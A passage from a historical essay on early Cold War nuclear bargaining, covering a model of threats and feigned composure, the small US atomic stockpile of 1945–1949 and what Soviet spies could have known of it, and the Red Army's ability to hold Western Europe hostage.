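If nobody pretends, calm is perfect evidence of firmness, and the threatener leaves calm targets alone. A single frightened target that hid its fear would then be left alone too, because the threatener would mistake it for a firm one. If half of the 60 hide their fear, the calm group contains 30 who would yield and 40 who would not, so p is 30/70, or about 43%. That is still above one third, so the threatener goes ahead. If all 60 hide their fear, every target looks calm. Calm then gives no information about firmness, so p returns to its original 60% and the threatener again goes ahead.

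Composure works best when it is rare, but every frightened target has a reason to feign it and loses nothing by trying. In this example, composure stops protecting anyone once more than 20 of the 60 frightened targets feign it.

The result depends on how likely the threatener initially thinks a target is to yield. If only 25 of the 100 targets would yield, all 25 could hide their fear and p would be 25%, below the threshold, so the threatener would leave everyone alone. Hiding fear protects a frightened target completely when most of the others are firm enough that threats aren't worth making, because the threatener can't pick out the few who would give in. It doesn't change a threatener's well-founded belief that most targets give in.

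In the model, the 40 targets who really would resist are also worse off when the others hide their fear. The threatener would leave them alone if the others showed it, but instead threatens them too, and they have to go through with their defiance. So they have good reason to look for a way to prove their firmness that a frightened target could not copy.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without risking or giving up anything, so a frightened party can make it as easily as a firm one. Stalin, for example, could have written his remark to Werth about the weak-nerved whether he was frightened or firm.

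The American political scientist Robert Jervis studied the problem from the observer's side in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that he combined Schelling's interest in bargaining with the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people present themselves in everyday life. Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can send with little effort, from indices, which are hard to fake because faking them would demand too much of the actor or because they are part of the actor's makeup. An interview is a signal. A private order that an adversary intercepts is closer to an index, because its author was not performing for that adversary. However, once people know what an observer treats as an index, they have a reason to manipulate it.

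In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon, another political scientist, made this kind of concealment part of his explanation of why governments fight when war brings losses and some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off. He argued that leaders know more than their opponents about their own strength and resolve, meaning their willingness to accept losses rather than concede, and have an incentive to misrepresent both. An American negotiator who understood this would have discounted Soviet calm because the Soviets wanted him to see it.

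A costly signal avoids this difficulty because a party unwilling to resist would not accept the cost of imitating it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two ways for leaders to send one. They can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilise troops before a crisis is decided, or they can tie their own hands by making a public commitment, so that they would lose support at home if they broke it. In his models, leaders never bluff with either kind. Slantchev adds that military moves do both, since they cost money whatever happens and also make it harder to back down. Kai Quek, who thinks there are more than two ways, tested four kinds of costly signal in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. In the experiments, each could improve credibility when the costs were high, and one helped even when the costs were low.

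By these standards, much of the Soviet display was weak. Stalin had no voters to punish him for backing down, so public words tied his hands less than they would have tied an American president's. The crash programme was enormously expensive, but he kept it secret, so it could not persuade anyone. Letting the London conference fail was a stronger signal, because it delayed the peace treaties and Western recognition of Romania's government. Stalin privately expected to lose nothing by it, but Byrnes did not know that, and if he thought the failure hurt Moscow, he might reasonably have taken Molotov's stubbornness as a sign of resolve.

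Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that even statements that require no sacrifice can carry information when they risk a breach in relations beyond the matter in dispute. A government that does not care enough about an issue to fight over it will hesitate to speak as though it did, because the other side may start treating it as an enemy. By this argument, Molotov's behaviour in London was more informative than Stalin's answers to Werth, because Molotov was insulting governments whose goodwill had some value to Moscow. Stalin surrounded his remark about the bomb with assurances of friendship, which reduced the risk of a breach and so made the remark less informative.

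How much leaders have to prove also depends on what the dispute is about. Schelling points out in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had sat up all night checking whether that was the right policy. People expect armies to defend their homelands, whereas a British government might have decided either way about declaring war on Germany over Poland. Soviet leaders hardly needed to prove that they would resist an invasion of Russia, but they had much more to prove when the question was whether they would accept a failed conference, or some years of bad relations with Washington, rather than give way over the government of Romania.

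### Raising the cost of being defied

A target can also discourage a threat by raising K, without changing the threatener's beliefs. It can do this by holding a counter-hostage, something the threatener values that the target can damage in return, by means unlike the threatener's own. Stalin's counter-hostage was Western Europe, which was within reach of the Red Army. Say the counter-hostage raises K from 5 to 20. The threshold then rises from one third to 20/30, or two thirds. If all the frightened targets hide their fear, p is still 60%, but the average value of a threat is now 6 − 8 = −2, so the threat is no longer worth making.

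A counter-hostage works differently from composure, which withholds information from the threatener. When the target holds a counter-hostage, the threatener knows no less about the target than before and still thinks it will probably yield, but refrains because it would lose too much if it were wrong.

In the model, hiding fear and holding a counter-hostage each depend on the other, at least to some extent. A threatener that is certain the target will yield does not expect to suffer the loss K, so it does not care whether K is 5 or 20. A government with an excellent counter-hostage can therefore still invite a threat by showing fear. In practice, a counter-hostage would probably also lower p, the chance that the target yields, because a target that can hit back has more reason to refuse, but the example leaves this out.

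A counter-hostage gives no physical protection. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling contrasts military strength with the power to hurt. Opposing strengths can cancel out, but hurting one side does little or nothing to reduce the other's pain. The ability to hurt back affects the other side's willingness to begin. Soviet tanks in Paris could not have shielded Leningrad from an atomic bomb, but they could have given an American president a reason not to order the attack.

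The damage to the two sides can also be unequal. Schelling notes in the 1956 essay that someone may succeed in threatening to smash an old car with a new one. K only has to be large compared with what the threatener hopes to gain. A target facing annihilation might therefore deter a minor demand with a fairly modest counter-hostage, but it would need a far better one if the threatener wanted something badly.

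Picking the right hostage is hard because the target has to know what the threatener values. In discussing the old practice of exchanging hostages, Schelling notes that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he doesn't secretly dislike her. A threatener can exploit the same doubt by acting as if it does not care what happens to the hostage. The target may then feign indifference to the weapon while the threatener feigns indifference to the hostage.

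A threatener with a high K can also make a smaller threat by committing to only some chance of carrying out the punishment. Schelling calls this a fractional threat. In the example with K at 20, suppose the threatener leaves the punishment to a coin toss and loses the 20 only if it goes ahead. The threat's average value is now 6 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 20) = 2, so it is worth making again. Any chance below 75% would make it worthwhile, provided that it still frightens the target into yielding. For a punishment as terrible as an atomic attack, quite a small chance might be enough. Schelling admits that his calculation rests on a rather special assumption, that a smaller threat fails no more often than a large one. Still, the calculation shows why a counter-hostage that would deter an outright ultimatum might not deter a government from running risks in a crisis.

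### How calm can go wrong

Schelling thought that a person who seemed too stubborn to heed a threat, or unable to understand it, might keep the other side from making it. Real ignorance or disbelief could work even better because it would be more convincing. But this works only if the threatener has not yet committed itself. After that, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town", and the threatener may have to do something neither side wanted.

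Showing no reaction to a threat is only useful if the other side understands that the threat isn't being taken in. He gives the example of soldiers facing a riot, who should avoid eye contact and not blush at the jeers, so that the rioters can see no message is getting through. If the rioters wrongly think the soldiers are taking in their threats, they may commit themselves and then feel obliged to act.

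If a threatener takes the target's calm for disbelief, it can explain the weapon again, more bluntly, or demonstrate it. Truman had misread Stalin's calm at Potsdam in a similar way, as ignorance. A target that wants to discourage threats should therefore look as if it understands the danger but is unimpressed. By that standard, Stalin's answer to Werth was better judged than his silence at Potsdam. He conceded that the American monopoly created a threat, which made it harder to think he needed a demonstration.

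The other difficulty arises when the calm party later wants to compromise. A concession brings the two positions closer, but it also changes how firm the opponent thinks the conceding party is, and Schelling warns that it may expose an earlier commitment as a fraud. In the model, suppose all 60 frightened targets are hiding their fear and one gives in to a threat. The threatener's estimate of the chance that this target is frightened rises from 60% to 100%, and next time even a K of 20 will not deter the threatener.

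Costly signals make this worse because they work by making retreat painful. According to an essay on Schelling in War on the Rocks, earlier writers had noticed negotiators taking public positions that made retreat difficult, but attributed this to error or emotion. Schelling saw that negotiators might do so precisely to make retreat difficult. But a government that has staked its reputation on never giving in to pressure may have to refuse a bargain it would otherwise like, because its rivals would see acceptance as surrender.

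Schelling advises a side that wants to concede to find an "excuse", preferably a new reading of its old position that even the opponent can accept. The opponent can help by agreeing that the concession fits what that side has said all along. The opponent may also have to give up some of the satisfaction of winning, because the other side will not concede if the reward for extracting a concession looks too great.

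A target can also try to keep the threat away from the subjects it expects to bargain over. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, and one wants to threaten a punitive change in some other tariff. If the other country's delegates have authority to discuss only cheese and automobiles, the country making the threat has to postpone it. Molotov's request to move atomic energy to the end of the Moscow agenda worked in a similar way.

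## How small was the American stockpile, and what did Soviet spies report about it?

In September 1946, when Stalin told Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were "utterly insufficient" to decide a war, the United States had about nine of them. His answer took much less nerve if he knew that than if he imagined a few hundred. According to a common account, he did know, because his spies had infiltrated the American project. The American figures are now public, so we can check how large the stockpile was and how much any spy could have reported about it.

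### The count, year by year

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists the number of bombs in the stockpile for each year from 1945 to 1961, along with the numbers built and retired. The totals up to 1948 were already public. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) credits the release to Hazel O'Leary, then secretary of energy. The Pentagon did not publish the totals for years after 1961 until 2010.

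In the table below, "built so far" is a running total of the department's yearly figures. The last column comes from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group.

| Year | Official total | Built that year | Retired that year | Built so far | NRDC year-end total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
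| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 6 | 56 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 3 | 179 | 235 |

Some accounts give 56 bombs for 1948 instead of 50, including Carnegie Quarterly in its review of Holloway's book. The table suggests why. By 1948 the Americans had built 56 bombs for the stockpile and retired six, so 56 is probably the number built and 50 the number still on hand. (Retiring a bomb could simply mean taking it out of the stockpile to convert or modify it.)

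The NRDC's figures appear to disagree more seriously, since they are more than twice the official ones for 1947 and 1948. Gartner gives the same numbers in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The date of the count explains part of the difference. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, find 13 warheads at the end of June 1947, which matches the official total for that year. The official figures therefore seem to be mid-year counts, and the NRDC's year-end counts.

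But the NRDC's totals appear to be calculated from the official figures. Each total from 1945 to 1959 is the midpoint of two neighbouring official figures, rounded up where necessary. The midpoint of 13 and 50 is 31.5, which gives 32 for the end of 1947, and the midpoint of 50 and 170 is 110. Whoever compiled the totals evidently used these midpoints to estimate the year-end stockpile, so the higher series adds no new evidence. The one official entry that doesn't fit a mid-year count is the 2 for 1945, since the first atomic test only took place that July.

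These bombs were all of roughly the same class as those dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The 13 bombs of 1947 had a combined yield equal to about 260,000 tons of TNT, or 20,000 tons each. In early April 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the new civilian agency in charge of the programme, first reported to Truman, the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, and none was fully assembled.

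Norris and his two co-authors blame the slow start on scarce materials and laborious production methods. Engineers wanted to rework the Nagasaki bomb to make it easier to manufacture, but some essential parts were in short supply, and acceptable new ones did not arrive until April 1947. Production of the first model designed for mass manufacture began in March 1949, just over five months before the Soviet test. The American arsenal was therefore tiny for most of the atomic monopoly and became large only near the end.

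### Who in Washington knew

Few people in the American government or armed forces knew how many atomic bombs the country had. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether it had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs", and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, high-ranking military men and a few others could answer. McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the question of whether to publish the number was central to democratic government.

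Truman was among the few who received briefings. In May 1948 the commissioners told him about new tests, in which one design had released nearly twice the energy of the Trinity bomb, and explained what this would mean for the stockpile. According to CrimeReads, he rubbed the back of his neck and said that it was enough to wipe out a good part of the world. He wished that "Stalin and his boys" could see one of these things, because then there would be no question of another war. The stockpile then held about fifty bombs. Truman's remark suggests that he still thought, much as he had at Potsdam, that Stalin did not yet grasp what the bomb could do.

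Outsiders found the size of the stockpile very hard to guess. In the mid-1980s, Norris and two American colleagues estimated that it had reached seven hundred by 1950. They knew the subject as well as anyone outside government and had decades of released documents, but the official total for 1950, published a few years later, was 299. Soviet analysts in the 1940s had spies, but far fewer documents and much less time than the Americans.

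This secrecy probably helped the United States in its dealings with Moscow, whether or not anyone intended it to, because a government with nine bombs is more frightening when its rival doesn't know how few it has. A Soviet agent who learned the real figure would therefore have been very useful to Stalin.

### Getting a bomb to a Soviet city

The United States could have done less with its bombs than their number suggests. From 1946 until mid-1948 it had only about thirty to thirty-five bombers able to carry an atomic bomb, all B-29s in one unit at Roswell, New Mexico, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. In a war, the Air Force would have had to move these bombers to bases within range, presumably along with bombs and the people to assemble them. American planners expected to be retreating from the European mainland at the same time.

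Assembly was another bottleneck. In 1948 a team of thirty-nine people needed nearly two days to assemble a single bomb, and in the middle of that year all the assembly teams could prepare only two bombs a day. At that pace, the fifty bombs in the stockpile would have taken twenty-five days to prepare, so even if Truman had ordered an all-out attack, it would have taken several weeks.

The crews were also badly out of practice. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack to test his bombers, and not one crew hit the target. The historian Edward Kaplan, whom the chapter quotes, reports that over 303 practice runs the circular error probable was 10,100 feet, meaning that half of the runs came within that distance of the target. That is nearly two miles, which was more than the effective radius of a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima,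 so at least half of the runs would have left the target more or less undamaged. In a large city, though, a bomb that missed by two miles could still kill a great many people.

Two newer bombers, the B-50 and the B-36, began entering service in June 1948. The B-36 had a range of 7,200 miles and could fly over the Arctic from American bases without refuelling, which would eventually make overseas bases less important. But the Air Force had few of these aircraft at first, and their crews had little experience with them. It also lacked detailed information about Soviet targets and had no fighters to escort the bombers. Anyone in Moscow who knew only the number of bombs would not have known most of the reasons an American attack might fail.

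### What the Harmon committee expected

In October 1948, a few months into the Berlin blockade, the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic offensive would do to the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to a committee of two officers each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon. The committee studied the opening phase of a war plan called Trojan, in which Strategic Air Command would attack seventy urban areas, mostly with atomic bombs, in about thirty days. In mid-1948 the entire American stockpile had held fewer than seventy atomic bombs.

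Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They thought the oil industry would suffer especially badly and aviation petrol would quickly run short. As many as 2.7 million people might die and another four million be injured, depending on how well the Soviets protected themselves. The seventy cities had 28 million inhabitants, and many of the survivors would lose their homes.

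The committee did not think the attack would win the war. It expected the industrial losses to be temporary, and it did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or its hold over the population to weaken critically. The officers thought atomic bombing would confirm what propaganda had told most Soviet people about foreign powers and increase their will to fight. An uncertain number of others might begin to hope for liberation, but they would have little effect on the war unless they had much better opportunities. The attack would also cause a psychological crisis, and if the Allies did not exploit it promptly, the later Soviet reaction would work against them.

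The bombing would not seriously impair Soviet forces' ability to advance quickly into selected parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Those forces would weaken later, first as fuel ran out and then as aircraft and other equipment wore out. How soon would depend on how much the Soviets had stored, and the Americans had little reliable information about that. The committee also warned that atomic attacks would encourage every side to use whatever weapons of mass destruction it had.

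The report partly supports what Stalin had told Werth. A group of American officers agreed that atomic bombs alone could not decide a war, even when the stockpile was nearly nineteen times as large as it had been during his interview. But they also called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet ability to make war, described the advantages of using it early as "transcending", and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. The 2.7 million deaths would have been about a tenth of the Soviet toll in the Second World War, all within a month.

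Even these estimates assumed that crews would place every planned bomb on target, because the Joint Chiefs had told the committee to leave out the chances of getting the bombers through, which another study was examining. The officers underlined that assumption in their report. Harmon and colleagues also assumed a bombing error of 3,000 feet, less than a third of the error LeMay's crews had made a few months earlier. The real damage would probably have been smaller, at least with the crews of early 1949.

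The Joint Chiefs accepted the conclusions with some reservations. They thought such sudden destruction would slow Soviet recovery more than the committee implied. They described the findings on morale as informed opinion about an "abstruse and controversial matter". They also expected the Soviets to use any weapons of mass destruction they had, whatever the Americans did.

For its report, the committee relied on an estimate of Soviet war plans by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which analysed such plans for the Joint Chiefs. The intelligence officers admitted in the estimate that nobody had told them about the timing, scale or effectiveness of possible atomic attacks, so they could not say how these would affect a Soviet advance. If a Soviet agent had stolen the estimate, Moscow would have learned that the Americans might use atomic bombs but not how many they had.

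### What a production rate gives away

A spy does not have to count finished bombs to learn something about the stockpile. Each bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, meaning the uranium-235 or plutonium in which the explosive chain reaction takes place, and in the 1940s only a few enormous plants could make it. If the plants began with a stock S, produced an amount r every month, and each bomb needed at least m, then after t months the number of bombs could not be greater than

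(S + rt) / m.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plants start with no material and make 12 units a month, and that a bomb needs at least 6. They can supply at most two bombs a month, or 24 after a year. Someone who learned only the production rate could rule out a stockpile of a hundred bombs by then.

Dividing American output of bomb material by the amount in a single bomb gives an upper limit, and the real number of bombs may be well below it. Some material is always still being processed, some goes into experiments, and tests use up whole bombs. A shortage of any other essential part also limits the total. If only one such part arrives each month, at most 12 bombs can be built in a year, and the unused material will pile up. American bomb-builders had this kind of problem until 1947. Norris and his co-authors mention missing components but describe stocks of enriched uranium as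 plentiful. A Soviet analyst who relied on this calculation would thus have got a number that was too high.

The ceiling also goes out of date. If engineers learn to build a bomb with 4 units of material instead of 6, the same plants can supply enough for three bombs a month instead of two. The Americans began to use their material more effectively from the end of 1947, and Moscow could not have learned this from a rate reported in 1945. New plants or closures would also change r. To keep its estimate reliable, Moscow needed fresh reports on production and on what was going wrong in the factories.

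### Spies who were close to the figures

In September 1945 Klaus Fuchs told his courier, the American chemist Harry Gold, how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. This is the best-attested Soviet intelligence on the size of the stockpile. It was timely, because Stalin had just ordered the crash programme and Molotov was facing Byrnes in London that month. Fuchs also knew from his work at Los Alamos how much material a bomb required, so he could give Moscow everything it needed to calculate the maximum number of bombs the United States could have.

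Other sources were closer to the plants. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), the historian of Soviet espionage describes George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted Koval and, by chance, sent him to work on radiation safety at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project produced its enriched uranium. He later worked at a project site in Ohio and stayed with the project until 1946. Haynes also describes Russell McNutt, an engineer who helped design the Oak Ridge plants from an office in New York. His Soviet handlers wanted him to move to Tennessee, but he had a family and had invested in a summer resort, so he refused.

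OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) mentions a physicist, code-named MAR, who was already supplying information when he transferred in October 1943 to Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State. Someone in his position or Koval's might have learned a good deal about output, and plans for a factory give some idea of its capacity. But neither account mentions any of these men reporting the number of bombs, and the United States had no stockpile until 1945.

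Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to join the British atomic programme. He continued to pass secrets to Soviet intelligence intermittently until investigators caught him, and he confessed in January 1950. At his later meetings he could have told Moscow a great deal about British work and about what he remembered from Los Alamos. He is a much less likely source for American production in 1947 or 1948, because McMahon's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had stopped most American sharing of atomic information with Britain and he no longer had inside access.

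Donald Maclean was better placed in those years. He was a British diplomat who spied for Moscow as one of the Cambridge Five. OSTI notes that he was a British liaison with the Atomic Energy Commission in Washington in 1947 and 1948, so he dealt regularly with the agency that owned the bombs just as the stockpile began to grow. Much of the remaining atomic business between the two governments concerned how to divide uranium ore. He would have learned something about how much the Americans intended to produce from forecasts of ore supplies, but these are an even less direct guide to the number of finished bombs than a production rate is. OSTI does not credit him with reporting any stockpile figure. It also seems unlikely that the Americans would have told a foreign liaison officer what they were keeping from their own intelligence committee.

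### Did Moscow know the exact number?

Carnegie Quarterly's review of Holloway makes the strongest version of the claim, that thanks to Fuchs, the Soviets knew the United States had only nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948. This is hard to reconcile with Fuchs's career. He gave Gold the production rates in September 1945, before any of those totals existed, and he had left Los Alamos by the time the Americans built the 43 bombs that the Department of Energy lists for 1948. He could not have predicted the totals from the rates, because the increase from 4 new bombs in one year to 43 in the next depended on solving problems with parts and assembly that he did not witness.

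The figure of 56 is another reason for doubt. If it is the total number of bombs built, as the official table suggests, it seems to come from a later history rather than a spy's estimate of the arsenal on a particular date. Perhaps the reviewer combined two points, that Fuchs reported on production and that the stockpile was very small, into a claim that Fuchs had reported the size of the stockpile.

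The historian Vojtech Mastny claims more cautiously, in a passage quoted in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, that Soviet intelligence supplied "accurate enough information about America's fighting potential", including the number of atomic bombs. That wording leaves room for error, and an estimate of ten to thirty bombs in 1947 would have been accurate enough for most purposes. Mastny doesn't name a source for the number in that passage, but his claim fits a Soviet estimate based on Fuchs's rates and whatever else agents picked up.

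In the chapter, the political scientist Paul Avey finds it unclear how much Stalin and other senior officials knew about the precise details of American war plans, but he thinks they almost certainly knew the general outlines. He cites the historian Raymond Garthoff, who writes that Soviet intelligence obtained secret American and British assessments, including contingency plans that involved atomic weapons. A full plan might list the bombs allotted to each target, which would be a better guide to the stockpile than any production rate. But the Joint Intelligence Committee did not know how many bombs there were, so even a highly secret document on a war with the Soviet Union could leave the numbers out.

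Moscow probably had a decent idea of the scale of the American arsenal in 1945 and 1946 and a weaker one by 1948. Soon after the war, Soviet analysts could have been confident that the Americans did not have hundreds of bombs. By the time the stockpile began to grow quickly, the best-placed sources on production had left, and Moscow's estimate could have been wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

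### What reached Stalin

Before Fuchs's material could influence Stalin, Gold had to get it to Soviet officers in the United States, who had to send it to Moscow, where Beria controlled much of what happened to atomic intelligence. Reports could reach Beria quickly. He received a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945, a month after Gold's meeting with Fuchs. The production rates may have arrived at about the same time, but no surviving evidence cited in these accounts shows that Stalin read them or used them to work out a number of bombs.

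Beria had also been slow to trust his own spies. Carnegie Quarterly quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who recalled that Beria suspected from the beginning that their reports were disinformation, meant to trick the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future. Hiroshima proved that the bomb existed, but not how many the Americans had. Moscow could compare Fuchs's reports on the bomb's design with those of Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos who spied separately and did not know about Fuchs. But if the later stockpile figures came from a single source, or from an analyst's calculations, Beria had good reason to treat them as guesses.

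There is one hint about the numbers Soviet leaders had in mind. Andrei Gromyko, a senior diplomat at the time and later foreign minister, recalled long afterwards that when the General Staff learned of the bomb, it worried about what would happen once the Americans had ten or fifteen of them. The officers presumably thought the existing stockpile was smaller than that, which was correct until about 1947.

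If Stalin did have a good estimate, he could make little public use of it. If he had told Werth that the Americans had only nine bombs, he would have embarrassed Truman but also started a search for whoever had told him. Calling the bombs "insufficient" let him belittle the arsenal without showing whether he knew its size.

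## Could the Red Army have held Western Europe hostage?

Stalin could not tell the world how few bombs the Americans had, but everyone already knew about the Red Army. It occupied eastern Germany, and no force between there and the Atlantic looked capable of stopping it. Stalin could therefore counter the American threat to Soviet cities by holding Western Europe hostage. If an American president attacked those cities with atomic bombs, Stalin could order his troops west.

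### How an atomic war might have gone

If Truman had ordered an atomic attack in the summer of 1948, the Air Force would have needed weeks to deliver its few dozen bombs. The Harmon committee expected such bombing to do little at first to slow a Soviet advance. Soviet troops already in Germany could have relied on their stockpiled supplies for a while.

Stalin had almost no way to hit the United States in return. In the Naval Historical Center's *Stalin's Cold War Military Machine* (1991), the aviation historian Von Hardesty describes the wartime Soviet air force as a kind of flying artillery for the army. Soviet factories had built more than 36,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft but only 79 Pe-8 four-engined long-range bombers. The National Security Council (1948), which advised the president, thought the Soviet Union could wage serious submarine warfare against the Americans and send a limited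 number of bombers on one-way flights.

Stalin could have responded to an atomic attack by sending his army into western Germany, France and the Low Countries. By the time the American bombing had taken full effect, the United States might have lost the region it had just fought a war to free. A president considering an atomic attack would have had to weigh that loss against whatever he hoped to gain.

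Holding Western Europe hostage could deter the Americans only if they cared what happened to it, and there was little doubt that they did. George Marshall, the secretary of state, said that Soviet domination of all Germany would be the greatest threat to the security of every Western nation, including the United States. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, American officials ranked Western Europe with Japan and the Middle East as regions they could not let a rival control, because of their industry or resources. They feared that a Soviet Union running the factories of the whole continent might eventually defeat the United States, or at least force it to live as an armed camp. Stalin could also see how much the Americans wanted to keep Western Europe, since Congress had just agreed to pay for its recovery under the Marshall Plan.

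A Soviet advance might also have given Soviet cities some physical protection. The B-29s needed bases within range, and the Soviet military looked at ways of attacking American airfields in Europe and Asia. An army that reached the Channel would have captured any of those airfields on the continent. The airfields in Britain would have been much harder to deal with, so the protection would have been partial at best.

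### The forces on each side

The usual estimate of the Soviet army in 1948 was 175 divisions. The table shows the chapter's figures. The Western total is a British estimate from March 1949.

| | Soviet side | Western side |
|---|---|---|
| In place in Europe | 30–35 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe | About 10 divisions and some brigades |
| Further back | 135–140 divisions inside the Soviet Union | About 10 American divisions around the world |
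| Other allies | 90–100 weaker divisions from Eastern Europe | Included above |

The Americans had 114,550 soldiers and airmen in Germany, but their main combat units amounted to two divisions, which were busy with occupation duty. Kugler (1990), in *Laying the Foundations*, counts the Western forces in Central Europe in 1948 differently, as six divisions and 27 brigades, equal in strength to nine full divisions. They had about 600 tanks and 600 aircraft. He estimates that American reinforcements would have added two divisions and 450 aircraft after 45 days of mobilisation. American analysts expected the Soviet army to grow to more than 300 divisions in the same 45 days.

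A Soviet division was smaller and weaker than an American one. In 1948 American intelligence credited a Soviet rifle division with half the combat power of an American infantry division, and a mechanised division with two thirds the power of an American armoured one. By that estimate, the 30 to 35 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe were worth between 15 and 23 American divisions. Against ten Western divisions, the Soviet advantage was therefore about two to one, compared with more than three to one by a simple count of divisions. That is a much less comfortable margin for an attacker, but the Soviet Union had far more troops to send forward, and the Western powers had very few.

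The United States had the advantage in a long war. Its economy was still more than twice the size of the Soviet one in 1949, so it could expect to outproduce the Soviet Union over several years, as it had outproduced Germany and Japan. It also had a large navy and a strategic air force. But Western Europe was at risk because a war there might be over in weeks or months.

### Six months to Cairo

On 24 November 1948, during the Berlin blockade, Truman approved the conclusions of a National Security Council paper, NSC 20/4. NSC 20/4 reported an intelligence estimate that Soviet forces could overrun all of continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months, while also occupying important places on the mainland of the Far East. Britain would meanwhile come under severe air and missile bombardment.

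Other estimates were much shorter. Some American analysts thought the Soviet army might need as little as two months, and *Time* once reported that the Soviet General Staff expected to occupy Western Europe within three weeks. Kugler, writing forty years later, thinks that in a purely conventional war in 1949 Soviet forces would almost certainly have reached the Channel within a few days. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different things. Reaching the Channel is a far smaller task than conquering Spain, Italy, Scandinavia and Egypt, and Kugler leaves out the atomic bomb.

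NSC 20/4 is more cautious than the six-month figure suggests. It states in a footnote that the estimate describes what Soviet forces could do, not what Soviet leaders intended, and does not allow for the effect of any American response. According to the paper, such rapid expansion would strain Soviet supply lines and the Soviet economy. If the United States attacked from the air and encouraged resistance in the occupied countries, the Soviet Union might be unable to hold what it had taken. Soviet control of Europe would add to Soviet power only if Stalin had enough time to consolidate it.

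The military planners nevertheless assumed that they would lose most of the continent. They expected Allied troops to withdraw to Britain and to the area around Cairo and Suez, and perhaps to hold on in Italy or Spain. By the summer of 1946 they had decided that the main early effort against the Soviet Union would have to be an air attack, probably with atomic bombs. While the bombing wore down Soviet industry, the United States would raise a large army, as it had after Pearl Harbor, and either threaten Russia directly or fight its way back into Europe.

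Jeffrey Michaels, a historian of strategy, cites British minutes from October 1949 in which General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "cringed" at the thought of another amphibious landing in Europe. In *Visions of the next war or reliving the last one?*, Michaels argues that Western officials could not work out how the Soviet Union might conquer Western Europe and then go on to defeat the United States. They believed that this problem alone was probably enough to deter Moscow. If so, both sides could see the limits of holding Western Europe hostage. Stalin could take a region the Americans badly wanted to keep, but he would then have to fight them for years, and they would have the bomb.

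### Were there really 175 divisions?

Historians have argued for decades about whether the Soviet army could have done what the Americans feared. The best-known sceptic is the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose article *Stalin's Postwar Army Reappraised* appeared in the winter of 1982–83. Evangelista argued that many of the 175 divisions were far below full strength, and that demobilisation had cut the army much further than Western publics realised. Many of the remaining troops were needed for occupation duties. In a passage that Michaels quotes, he says that the Joint Chiefs used inflated estimates "to predict invasions that the Soviets were incapable of executing".

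Soviet figures that became available later support much of this. In a paper for the Naval Historical Center, the military analyst David Isby reports that the Soviet Union demobilised more than eight and a half million people between 1945 and 1948, leaving 2,874,000 in service, and cut its divisions from 590 to 158. In March 1948 a US Army spokesman gave a much higher estimate of about four million, which the New Zealand newspaper *Press* printed in *Russian Army's Strength* (1948). He counted three million in the army and security troops, 450,000 in the air force and 600,000 in the navy. The two totals may not cover the same people, because the Soviet one probably leaves out security troops, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap of more than a million.

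Rough arithmetic shows that most Soviet divisions could not have been ready to fight at full strength. If the Soviet total of 2,874,000 covers all the armed forces, and the American estimates for the air force and navy were about right, the army had some 1.8 million people. That is 10,000 to 12,000 for each division, depending on whether there were 175 divisions or 158, and that includes everyone in headquarters, depots, training schools, and the artillery and engineer units outside the divisions.

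Defenders of the original estimates reply that hollow divisions could be filled. Stalin's commanders had reduced many old divisions to regiments within other divisions, ready to be expanded again on mobilisation. Karber and Combs (1998), in *The United States, NATO, and the Soviet threat to Western Europe*, point out that the army's 175 divisions had inherited much of the equipment of about 500 wartime divisions (see also Duffield's 1998 commentary on their article). The Soviet Union also had millions of recently discharged veterans. A US Army study of 1946 projected that by 1948 it could have 84 divisions facing Europe after five days of mobilisation and 270 after thirty.

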